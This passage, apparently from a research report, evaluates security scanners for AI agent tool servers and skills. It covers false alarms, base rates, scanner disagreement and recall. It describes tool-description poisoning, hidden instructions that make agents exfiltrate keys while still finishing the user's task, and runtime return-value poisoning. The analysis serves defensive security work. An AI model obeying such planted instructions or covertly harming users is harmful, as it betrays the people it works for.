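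The six genuine alarms were also about powerful features, including a tool that can search the disk for passwords and another that runs arbitrary database commands. Counting these as genuine, but not a browser tool that runs any script, is a matter of judgment. Cankurt lists one of the database alarms as genuine in one place and false in another. The scanner's severity ratings did not help separate genuine alarms from false ones, since it rated 25 of the 27 as high.

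Cankurt reports a false positive rate of 78%, but this figure is the share of alarms that were wrong. Seven of the ten flagged servers had only false alarms. If the 23 servers without alarms were harmless, the scanner flagged 7 of 30 harmless servers, a false positive rate of 23%. Anyone who took 78% as the false positive rate would expect the scanner to flag most harmless servers in a registry.

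### Why rare malice is harder

None of these checks found a server whose publisher was clearly attacking its users. The census's poisoning patterns matched nothing, and the genuine alarms in Cankurt's test concerned openly described features. Li and Gao found suspicious tool descriptions on only 18 servers. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Another five told the model to use other tools, which can go wrong if two servers have tools with the same name. Malicious servers exist, such as postmark-mcp and the fake exchange servers, but they seem to be a tiny fraction of the total.

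That makes high precision very hard to achieve. In a hypothetical example, a registry has 10,000 servers, of which 20 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of the malicious servers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Malicious servers are ten times rarer here than in the earlier example of 1,000 servers.

The scanner catches 18 malicious servers and misses 2. It also flags 5% of the 9,980 harmless servers, which is 499. Only 18 of its 517 alarms are right, a precision of about 3.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of servers that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

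precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Perfect recall would raise the precision in this example only to 3.9%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18%.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to systems that monitor computers for break-ins, and expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore alarms that were usually wrong.

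Common vulnerabilities suffer much less from this problem. Suppose the same scanner, with the same error rates, looks for a flaw that affects 7.6% of the 10,000 servers, which is the census's corrected figure for high-severity problems:

| Hypothetical registry of 10,000 servers | Malicious servers | Vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with the problem | 20 | 760 |
| True alarms | 18 | 684 |
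| False alarms | 499 | 462 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 60% |
| Servers with the problem among those that pass | 2 of 9,483 | 76 of 8,854 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most servers are harmless in both cases. But there are 38 times as many true alarms, so the false ones make up a much smaller share of all alarms.

The comparison reverses for servers that pass the scan, which have about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being malicious and about a 1 in 120 chance of being vulnerable. The first figure is low mainly because malicious servers are rare. The chance was already only 1 in 500 before the scan.

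### Evidence from Python packages

PyPI, Python's public package store, has had this problem for years. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of malicious code on about 91,800 packages that appeared there over 37 days. They identified 216 as malicious, or 0.24%, which is close to the share in the hypothetical registry. The detector scores each package, and the user sets the minimum score that raises an alarm.

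| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Malicious packages missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 36 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 124 | 53.2% |

At the strictest of these settings, about half of the alarms were right, but the detector missed more than half of the malicious packages. A registry that wants few false alarms may have to accept that its scanner will miss many malicious packages.

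PyPI's administrators had even less tolerance for false alarms. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two members of PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher, and learned that administrators considered a false positive rate of even 0.01% too high. With 20,000 new releases a week, that rate would produce only two false alarms. But an administrator had about 20 minutes a week for malware reports, and the roughly 20 malicious packages that PyPI removed each week already took up that time, at a minute each.

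PyPI started a trial of automatic malware checks in 2020 and switched it off two years later. The detection tools that Vu and colleagues tested had false positive rates between 15% and 97%. At 15%, PyPI would have received about 3,000 false alarms a week.

### Reducing the false alarms

Some tool-server scanners fall far short of the rates that a registry would need. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 130 servers with known code vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had found free of them. Cisco's scanner, run with a model judge, flagged 27% of the vulnerable servers and 25% of the others, so an alarm from it was almost no evidence that a server was vulnerable. McpSafetyScanner, the early system of AI agents, did worse, flagging 36% of the vulnerable servers and 43% of the others.

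The comparison puts both scanners at a disadvantage. The flaws were in the code, but Cisco's judge was given descriptions and metadata. McpSafetyScanner produces prose reports, so Sun and colleagues had to change its instructions to get a yes-or-no verdict. But users who see "no findings" from such a scanner may well assume it checked for vulnerable code.

Sun and colleagues' own system flagged none of the 130 harmless servers and 120 of the 130 vulnerable ones. It traces input through the code, has an agent try to exploit the flaw on a running server, and reports a vulnerability only if the attack has a visible effect. The recall figure is inflated because the system had itself discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. Zero false alarms in 130 is also statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in a registry of 10,000 servers. The method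 is a better reason to expect few false alarms, because a successful attack is strong evidence that the flaw exists. No such test is available for a malicious server, because its harmful code is working as the publisher intended.

A cheaper approach is to send every alarm to a second scanner. In the hypothetical registry, a second scanner with the same error rates would keep about 16 of the 18 true alarms and 25 of the 499 false ones, raising precision from 3.5% to 39%. This works only if the two scanners make different mistakes. When Trend Micro's researchers asked Gemini to review its own alarms, it removed about one in seven. A second model rejected four in five of the rest, though some of those may have been real.

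The precision a user needs also depends on how many packages or servers they have to check. Montaruli and colleagues tried their detector on the 1,596 package releases relevant to a large software company over the same 37 days, with the loose setting that had produced 9,152 false alarms on PyPI. It raised 46 alarms, all of them false, since none of the company's packages were attacked in that period. Its precision was zero, but the company's security staff would have had only slightly more than one alarm a day to check. A company with a few dozen approved tool servers could similarly use a scanner that would raise too many false alarms for a registry to handle.

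## Do different scanners agree about the same servers?

Scanners disagree about most of the items that at least one of them flags. The most detailed comparisons cover agent skills. In two of them, 72% and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The largest comparison on tool servers also found inconsistent results, even though the scanners rated nearly every server as risky.

### Scanning the MCPZoo collection

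In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 unique tool servers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MCPZoo*, built an earlier release by downloading code from six public directories of servers and removing forks and copies, partly by grouping servers with very similar code and configuration files. Duplicates are common in such directories, and the newer collection has 113,927 servers if they are included.

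Many downloaded servers won't start, for example because a setting is missing or the code expects a folder that exists only on the developer's computer. Wu and colleagues therefore used an AI agent to work out what each server needed and build a container for it. If the build failed, the agent read the error messages and tried again, up to a limit. A server counted as running only if it started and answered basic requests, such as one for its tool list. They had 14,206 servers running in December 2025 and more than 37,288 by July 2026. Using running servers makes the test fairer for scanners that launch a server to get its tool list.

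Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alarms by hand and found that fewer than half were real. A server may have several alarms, so the share of false alarms can't be used as the share of safe servers.

A warning that applies to 96.89% of servers is of little use for choosing between them, even if the scanners miss nothing. If half of all servers are risky, a warning about a particular server can raise the probability that it is risky from 50% to 51.6% at most.

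### How far skill scanners overlap

For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 unique agent skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. Two of the marketplaces were ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and Skills.sh, which mostly points to skills stored on GitHub. The paper compares the scan results that these two display with results from Cisco's skill scanner and from its own analysis using the language model GPT-5.3.

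| Scanner | Skills flagged on ClawHub | Skills flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.93% | – |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | – |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76% |
| Snyk | – | 7.69% |
| Socket | – | 3.79% |

Some of this variation comes from the skills themselves. About 44% of ClawHub's skills include a script, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere, so scanners have more code to flag. But scanners also differ within a single marketplace. On Skills.sh, the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged seven times the share of skills that Socket did.

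All five scanners in the right-hand column examined the same 27,111 skills, of which 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by exactly one scanner, 1,629 by two, 540 by three, 168 by four and 33 by all five. The GPT-5.3 analysis flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of those that the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged. This implies that the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged about three times as many skills in this set.

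*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, allowing for the overlap that would occur even if the scanners raised alarms at random. VirusTotal, which passes files to about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 7.75% of the skills. A static scanner, which searches code and text for suspicious patterns, flagged 6.57%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to help assess a skill's instructions and declared capabilities, flagged 48.71%.

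VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 3,286 skills. If each had flagged as many skills as it did but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on about 2,545, so the real overlap was only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners.

### Why scanners disagree

Scanners often look for different things. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in files, while SkillSpector checks what a skill tells the agent to do and how much access it has. Among 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 (73%) and SkillSpector 14 (7%). Among those the review judged suspicious but not malicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%.

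Some tool-server scanners read descriptions and others read code. Zhao and colleagues built 120 malicious servers for a test, and mcp-scan detected only four, all with poisoned descriptions. A code scanner could give a different result from mcp-scan for nearly every server, even if both programs worked as designed.

Scanners also have different thresholds for raising an alarm. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined the results of three scanners on ClawHub and counted a skill as flagged if a scanner labeled it suspicious or malicious. The scanner based on a language model labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. If only "malicious" labels had counted, it would have had among the fewest flags of any scanner in these studies.

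Even the same scanner can flag very different shares of the same registry in two studies. VirusTotal flagged 36.20% of ClawHub skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' data and 7.75% in Koc and colleagues' snapshot of 31 May 2026. The registry had grown from about 17,000 skills to 67,000 between the two studies, so most skills in the later snapshot were new. The two studies may also have treated inconclusive results differently.

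The same scanner results can give different rates depending on whether skills or repositories are counted. On Skills.sh, 19.29% of skills were flagged by at least one of the marketplace's scanners. When Holzbauer and colleagues counted a repository as malicious if it contained at least one flagged skill, 45.89% of repositories qualified. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installations, the share was 61.40%, although popular skills were flagged slightly less often than others.

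If each skill has a probability *q* of being flagged, independently of the others, a repository with *n* skills is flagged with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* at 19.29%, this gives 47% for a repository with three skills and 88% for one with ten. Real alarms are not independent, since a developer tends to repeat the same habits, but larger repositories and servers with many tools still have more chances to be flagged. If a rule wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tools, it would flag about 13% of harmless 14-tool servers.

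Scanners also disagree when one of them lacks context. One skill that Koc and colleagues describe copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using a desktop application's login token. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but it was rated clean in the registry's review because it is open about what it does. Both results are reasonable, since the score reflects how much the skill can reach, while the review also covers whether that access suits the skill's purpose. A third of the skills rated clean in the review had a SkillSpector warning.

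### Taking the surrounding project into account

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether context could provide an innocent explanation for the alarms. They selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as serious risks, and left out those without a wider project to examine. They sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and its GitHub repository from the rest, and could download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with the project's documentation and code, and judged whether the project itself looked malicious.

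The two scanners had agreed on all 2,887 cases, but only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. About 72% of the skills matched the subject of the rest of their project at least moderately well, so many alarms had probably come from skills doing what their projects openly described. This suggests that agreement between scanners is weak evidence of malice if both lack the same context.

The 0.52% is not an estimate of how many of the skills were malicious. A case counted as suspicious if the skill fitted the project's code but the project looked suspicious and was not a security tool, so a malicious skill in an ordinary-looking project would have passed. The model also saw only up to 200 lines of the skill's instructions and the project's introduction, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files, so it would have missed harmful code elsewhere.

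There was no independent record of which skills were malicious, so Holzbauer and colleagues checked a sample by hand. Of the 20 repositories sampled, 18 were still available, and two researchers judged all of them benign. With a sample this small, the true malicious share could still plausibly be almost one in five. The reviewers also relied on the documentation and visible code, which a careful attacker would make look harmless.

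An attacker can also fake the context around a skill. The same study found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names someone else could register. An attacker who did so could copy the old documentation and add a malicious skill that seemed to belong there.

A similar check could reduce false alarms on tool servers. According to Kraishan, 79.4% of servers in the official registry declare a source repository, so most have some context to examine. The check would be cheap, since the analysis of skills cost about one US cent per case, or a fifth of that when the model could reuse earlier processing. But it would do little against something like postmark-mcp, because the harmful line sent email, which the package was supposed to do.

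### Counting any alarm, or requiring a majority

A registry that uses several scanners could reject every server that any of them flags, or only those that most of them flag. The two overlap studies show how much this choice matters.

| Skills examined | Flagged by any scanner | Flagged by a majority | Flagged by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,111 skills, five scanners (Holzbauer and colleagues) | 8,402 (31.0%) | 741 (2.7%) | 33 (0.1%) |
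| 67,453 skills, three scanners (Koc and colleagues) | 35,600 (52.8%) | 6,447 (9.6%) | 468 (0.7%) |

Rejecting every skill that any of the three scanners flagged would remove more than half of ClawHub and still miss 50 of the 206 skills that the registry's review judged malicious. Requiring flags from two scanners would reject far fewer skills, but it would catch at most 34 of the 206. The scanners raised 190 alarms on the 156 malicious skills they flagged, which leaves only 34 after counting one for each skill.

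Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for SkillSpector's maker, interpret the low overlap as a sign that each scanner covers a kind of risk the others miss, and conclude that a registry needs several. Their figures on malicious skills seem to support this, but the evidence is partly circular. The registry's review receives the scanners' results before it reaches a verdict, so a skill may count as malicious because VirusTotal flagged it. The reviewer is also a language model, like part of SkillSpector, so the two may share biases.

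Xiong and Zhang found that the three scanners on ClawHub disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills. For the same study, two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills from a pool of 276 whose files exactly matched an archived copy. They worked without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the skills they had labelled differently. They labelled a skill as deserving a flag if it raised a definite concern that a human should review, which is a broader standard than malice.

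The language-model scanner found 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, and 67% of its flags were correct. The static scanner found 22% of them, and VirusTotal found 25%. Among the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% deserved a flag.

These published rates are enough to estimate how the two rules would have performed on the pool, in which about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag:

| Rule | Share of problem skills found | Precision |
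|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner alone | 61% | 67% |
| Any of the three scanners | about 65% | about 57% |
| At least two of the three | between 21% and 43% | between 63% and 87% |

Adding the other two scanners to the first would have flagged about 25 more skills, only four or five of them correctly. If each scanner were good at catching problems the others miss, more of those extra flags should have been correct. Flagging only the skills that at least two scanners agreed on would have missed more than half of the problems.

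The estimates are rough because the sample was small, and the pool contained only skills that had not changed since March. It may also have included too little malware, which is what VirusTotal detects best. A registry might still want VirusTotal for catching malware, but it would do better to act on each scanner's alarms separately than to count how many scanners flag a skill. For example, it could block known malware and send doubtful instructions to a reviewer.

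### Why published figures on unsafe servers vary so much

Surveys of tool servers have reported that anywhere from about 1% to 97% are unsafe in some sense. The surveys scanned different collections, but much of the range comes from what they counted as unsafe.

*We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use*, by the security company PointGuard AI, reports that 67% of servers earned a D or an F and describes them as having serious security flaws. But security makes up only half of the grade. Another 30% depends on factors such as the licence, the publisher's status and how quickly the developer resolves issues, and the remaining 20% depends on popularity. A new server with flawless code and no users could therefore lose many points.

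PointGuard AI also presents a low grade as a direct sign of exposure to poisoned tool descriptions. In explaining its method, the company mentions scanning code, dependencies and passwords, but not inspecting descriptions. It sells a product that controls which servers a firm's agents can use, so it benefits if customers think most servers are unsafe.

The share of server builds flagged depends heavily on the threshold, even within a single data set. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that the security company Island scanned 33,563 server builds. Of these, 49% had at least one finding above the purely informational level, and 36% had a finding that Island's rules prioritise for review. Only 7.8% matched a rule about running code or commands. Island did not classify the prioritised findings as confirmed vulnerabilities.

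Some surveys include things that are not flaws in a server. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, covers a report by Ox Security on 15,465 servers. Nearly 16% of the 5,095 hostnames it analysed led to machines outside the United States, which matters to a company that must keep its data in the country but isn't a security hole. More than 2% no longer led anywhere, which is a more general danger because an attacker could buy some of them and impersonate the old servers. Muncaster also mentions a 2025 report by Backslash Security, which found severe flaws in about 70 of 7,000 servers.

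| Source | Published share | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 96.89% | Servers that existing scanners rated risky |
| PointGuard AI | 67% | Servers with a grade of D or F |
| Mitchell, on Island | 49% | Builds with any finding above informational |
| Mitchell, on Island | 36% | Builds with a finding prioritised for review |
| Kraishan | 11.14% | Servers with a high-severity pattern match |
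| Mitchell, on Island | 7.8% | Builds matching a rule on code or command execution |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 3.1% to 8.6% | Repositories estimated to be exploitable |
| Li and Gao | 2.7% | Servers whose tools contain certain code flaws |
| Muncaster, on Backslash | about 1% | Servers with severe flaws |

The shares tend to fall when the definition is narrower or the checking is stricter. Kraishan's figure drops to about 7.6% after correction for false alarms. Oliveira and Fiser's range treats a share of alarms as a share of repositories. It is wide mainly because they allow that their second AI agent may have thrown out up to 40% of the real vulnerabilities.

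Surveys that appear to measure the same problem can report very different rates. Kraishan's scanner reported unauthenticated network exposure for 9.57% of servers, while Island found 30 builds, or 0.09%, that combined network exposure with disabled authentication. Kraishan's rule needs only one of these signs, but Island's figure requires both in the same file. Without requiring disabled authentication, Island's scan found possible exposure to every network in 6.6% of builds.

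## How many malicious servers do scanners miss?

Researchers don't have a complete list of the malicious servers in a registry, so they have to measure recall on samples of servers or skills they know are malicious. Their results range from about 3% to almost 100%, and much of that variation comes from how they obtained the samples.

### Why recall is hard to measure

The registry census shows how misleading a recall figure can be, even for ordinary weaknesses. In Kraishan's hand-labelled sample, the scanner caught between 94% and 100% of the real problems in each class. But most of the sample consisted of alarms, and misses could be found only in the 120 files without alarms. These files made up 29% of the sample, whereas at least 98% of the files in the census had no alarm.

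A rough correction puts the scanner's recall much lower, at about 44%. The scanner raised 4,719 alarms, and at a precision of 0.68 about 3,200 of them were real. The sample contained two misses, which would scale up to roughly 4,000 files with overlooked problems. With so few misses, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

Malicious servers are too rare for a reviewer to measure how many a scanner misses by examining the servers it didn't flag. If one server in 500 were malicious and the scanner missed half of the malicious ones, the reviewer would have to examine about 1,000 unflagged servers, on average, to find one that it missed.

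Some testers create malicious servers themselves, so they know which servers a scanner should flag, but they have to guess what real attackers do. Others check suspicious servers from a marketplace by hand and confirm which are malicious. This gives them real attacks, but only ones that a scanner or a person had already noticed.

### The 120-server test

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues published an early test of how many malicious tool servers scanners detect. They generated 120 servers, ten for each of their twelve attack categories, and ran two open-source scanners on them. They counted a detection only when a scanner reported the actual attack, not when it gave an unrelated warning about the same server.

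The mcp-scan tool detected only four servers (3% of the total), all with poisoned tool descriptions. It mainly examines descriptions and the flow of information between tools, and most of the attacks were elsewhere. However, ten of the servers were in the poisoned tool metadata category, so mcp-scan also missed at least six attacks of the kind it was designed to find.

AI-Infra-Guard, run with the language model GPT-4o, did better. It reliably found malicious launch commands and harmful code, but often missed misleading text in places such as tool descriptions and outputs. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took about ten minutes. At that rate, scanning all 21,643 servers in the official registry one after another would cost about $10,800 and take 150 days. Zhao and colleagues considered the results unstable because they depend on a language model.

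The test weighted every category equally, but real attackers may use some methods much more than others, so the 3% does not estimate the share of real attacks mcp-scan would have caught. The test also included no harmless servers, so it did not measure how many false alarms AI-Infra-Guard would raise.

AI-Infra-Guard and mcp-scan (now Snyk Agent Scan) have both changed since 2025, so the 2025 results may not hold for the current versions. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer AI-Infra-Guard that audits servers against criteria written in ordinary language. It treats everything it reads as untrusted, to protect its own model from hidden instructions.

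### Tests on tool servers in 2026

In a later test, described in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 82 malicious versions of 31 real third-party servers and recorded sessions in which an AI agent used the servers in isolated containers. They then ran a newer scanner, version 4.8.1 of Cisco's, on the tool lists from these sessions, using its fixed rules without a language model.

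The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, a recall of 15.9%. It also flagged 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions, so it did about as well as flagging sessions at random. In the hypothetical registry with 20 malicious servers among 10,000, a server that passed a scan with these error rates would still have a 1 in 500 chance of being malicious.

The false positive rate measured in this test is probably higher than the true rate. The 1,140 other sessions included some with a malicious server whose attack had no effect, and an alarm about such a server counted as false.

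Recall was low partly because 52 of the 82 malicious versions had exactly the same tool list as the original server, so no scanner that reads only the tool list could have told them apart. In the other 30, the tool list had changed, but the rules often did not flag the change as harmful. Cisco's code scan might have caught some of the attacks, but King and colleagues did not test it.

A scanner can also miss problems because it can't properly analyse the language a server is written in. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner whose static analysis detected both Python servers in a collection of vulnerable servers, but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it did not yet support JavaScript properly. A clean result would therefore have been very little evidence that a JavaScript server such as Notebox was safe.

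The same scanner detected 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) in MCPTox, a benchmark of tool poisoning based on 45 real servers. But the ability to write files was among its most frequent findings, so it may have flagged some poisoned tools because of what they could do, without recognising the hidden instruction.

Recall is also zero for any attack that no scanner looks for. Shen and colleagues compared existing security tools with their catalogue of 38 threats and found seven that none of the tools covered. They judged coverage by what each tool was designed to do and did not test the tools.

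### Malicious skills on live marketplaces

Researchers have confirmed many more real attacks among agent skills than among tool servers. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills for Snyk, and 534 triggered at least one critical alarm. The researchers reviewed flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. Eight of those were still available on ClawHub when the report appeared.

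Snyk's three critical detectors each flagged 90% to 100% of the 76 skills. They ran on the mcp-scan engine, which had caught only 3% of the servers in the 2025 test. The detectors were newer and designed for skills, which may explain part of the improvement. But the 76 skills came from those that Snyk's scanner had flagged, so the sample could not include any malicious skills it had missed.

The 76 may also represent far fewer distinct attacks. Snyk counted renamed copies separately, and at least one publisher produced more than 40 skills following the same pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues lacked time to review every flagged skill, and they acknowledge that their recall figure holds only for their test set.

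In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) searched 134,934 skills on three marketplaces for malicious ones. In their detector, a small language model reads the whole skill, and the detector measures the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each passage. A larger model then judges only the five passages with the most attention. The method is based on the idea that a hidden instruction can work only if the agent's model pays attention to it.

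Scanning all the skills this way cost about $34, a small fraction of a cent each. The detector was designed to check a skill's written instructions, not separate scripts, so its cost is not directly comparable with AI-Infra-Guard's.

For comparison, Etteib and colleagues also had the larger model read each skill in full. Two of the researchers then reviewed 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as offensive security tools, and found 27 false alarms. They could not decide on the remaining 121 and left them out when calculating a precision of 83%.

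Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 hid the attack behind a useful function. One offered to back up the user's credentials securely but uploaded private keys. The five-passage detector found 68 of these 82, and the full reading found 37. Etteib and colleagues attribute the difference to long, ordinary documentation, which can distract a model that reads everything at once.

The overlap between the two methods allows a rough estimate of what both missed. The five-passage detector found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, the full reading found 81, and 59 were found by both. If the methods made independent mistakes, the detector's success on the 81 skills from the full reading would be a fair measure of its recall:

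recall ≈ 59 / 81 ≈ 73%

total malicious skills ≈ 109 / 0.73 ≈ 150

By this estimate, about 19 malicious skills escaped both methods. The true number is probably higher, because both methods used the same larger model as the judge and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In a laboratory test with known answers, the detector found only 11 of 21 malicious skills (52%) when its threshold was strict enough to avoid false alarms.

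Etteib and colleagues also ran two production scanners on 78 of the reviewed skills:

| Scanner | Overt attacks found (of 58) | Less obvious attacks found (of 7) | Harmless skills flagged (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-passage detector | 58 | 4 | 7 |
| SkillSpector | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The detector's 95% recall on this sample is inflated, because the sample contains only skills that one of the researchers' own methods had flagged. This selection also helps explain why the detector flagged more than half of the harmless skills. The recall of the other two scanners, 20% for SkillSpector and 15% for Cisco's, could be too low, because the sample excludes malicious skills that only they would have caught.

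Etteib and colleagues conclude that existing scanners miss most disguised attacks, but they base this on only seven attacks in this comparison that counted as less obvious. The labels are also hard to reconcile, because the comparison has 58 overt attacks while the full set of 131 has only 49 that were openly malicious. More worryingly, SkillSpector missed 45 of the 58 overt attacks and Cisco's scanner missed 49.

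### Instructions outside the text that scanners read

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five skill scanners on 28 clean skills and 36 compromised versions of them. The harmful instructions lay outside the text that the scanners read. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised skills, and every scanner flagged a larger share of the clean ones. Converting the published percentages into numbers of skills makes the reason clear:

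| Scanner | Clean skills flagged (of 28) | Compromised skills flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill scanner | 1 | 1 |
| SkillFortify | 2 | 2 |
| GoPlus AgentGuard | 3 | 3 |
| AgentVerus Scanner | 3 | 3 |
| ClawGuard Auditor | 4 | 4 |

Each scanner flagged the same number of compromised and clean skills. When the researchers compared the alarms by hand, they found that most were about material already in the clean versions. The scanners may therefore have detected none of the added instructions, and even the 11.1% overstates their recall.

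In tests of nine combinations of model and agent software, AI agents followed the instructions and carried out the harmful operation in 43.1% of cases. In 36.5% of cases, they also completed the user's task, so the user might have had no reason to suspect anything.

### High recall with many false alarms

A scanner can achieve high recall by flagging a large share of what it scans. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that Cisco's skill scanner, using a language model, found 97% of the harmful skills in the SkillTrustBench benchmark but also flagged 54% of the harmless ones. Cisco's conventional configuration had similar results in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which compares static and dynamic methods on 140 skills.

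A simple check is to subtract the false positive rate from the recall. The difference is zero for a scanner that raises alarms at random and 100 percentage points for a perfect one.

| Test of Cisco's skill scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMSkillRisk* | 2.8% | 3.6% | −1 |
| Etteib and colleagues | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% | 36 |
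| *SkillSentry*, with a language model | 97% | 54% | 43 |

The scanner's settings differed between these tests, and the 0% comes from only 13 harmless skills. Even so, its recall ranged from 3% to 97%, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate and a description of the sample.

### Why makers' own benchmarks look better

Some of the best results come from developers who tested a scanner on their own benchmark. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tested SkillFortify on 540 generated samples, a third of which were MCP server configurations and the rest agent skills. SkillFortify detected 250 of the 270 malicious samples (92.6%) and raised no false alarms on the 270 harmless ones. It detected only 76 of the 90 malicious server configurations (84%), because a short configuration file gives a scanner little to analyse.

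A developer who writes both the scanner and the test will probably have the same attacks in mind for both. Each of Bhardwaj's malicious samples contained one of 13 known types of attack, and the harmless samples were designed to contain no malicious behaviour. Real harmless skills often start other programs or contact websites, which can look suspicious. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a collection of real skills would be a "sterner test".

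In a small test in *MMSkillRisk*, SkillFortify flagged 2 of 28 clean skills, or 7%. On Bhardwaj's benchmark, the 95% interval for its false positive rate was 0% to 1.4%. That interval accounts only for chance variation among samples like the benchmark's generated ones, not for differences between those samples and real skills.

SkillFortify's recall on real malicious skills could be much lower than 92.6%, because Bhardwaj warns that they may combine several techniques or disguise themselves in ways that the generated samples do not. Bhardwaj still describes 92.6% as a lower bound on recall for attacks that are visible in a skill's content, because the benchmark also included 16 samples whose names imitated or clashed with those of other packages. SkillFortify cannot reliably recognise these samples without a list of legitimate names. If they were excluded, its recall would be 97%.

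Results on a benchmark that several teams use are easier to compare, though developers can still tune their scanners to it. SkillSentry's developers report 96% recall and a 4% false positive rate for it on SkillTrustBench. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports 95% and 7% for another scanner, also tested by its developers.

These are much better combinations than Cisco's scanner achieved on the same benchmark, but a false positive rate of 7% would still produce about 9,400 false alarms on a collection the size of the one Etteib and colleagues searched. A scanner with high recall on a fixed benchmark may also miss more malicious servers over time, because publishers who know its rules can try to avoid them.

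## What happens when a server runs that a scan beforehand cannot see?

A server's behaviour depends partly on things that a scan cannot examine beforehand, including the documents it opens and the other servers a user installs alongside it. Some researchers study this behaviour by running servers in isolation and recording what they do. Others limit what a server can reach while it runs, rather than trying to predict what it will do.

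### What exists only at runtime

A tool produces results only when it runs. If Notebox opens a rental contract, the text goes to the model, and whoever wrote the contract could have included instructions for the model. A scan of Notebox cannot find them, because the contract is not part of Notebox. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, call this attack return value poisoning, and it can work even if the server's publisher is honest.

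Behaviour can also depend on the input, the date or the user. A malicious Notebox could save most notes normally and send out only those containing the word "password", or it could send out nothing until someone at a particular company used it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third call. The new description instructs the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve the user's API keys. A scanner that requests the tool list once would get only the harmless version.

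A server can fetch code after it starts, as one of the fake exchange servers did. Notebox might download its PDF converter the first time a user opens a PDF. A scanner could flag the download but could not examine a program the publisher had not yet put at that address. A server can also assemble a suspicious address while it runs. Bühler and colleagues reproduce code from a Google Maps server that seems to contact Google but builds a different address from lists of character codes, so a text search for that address would find nothing.

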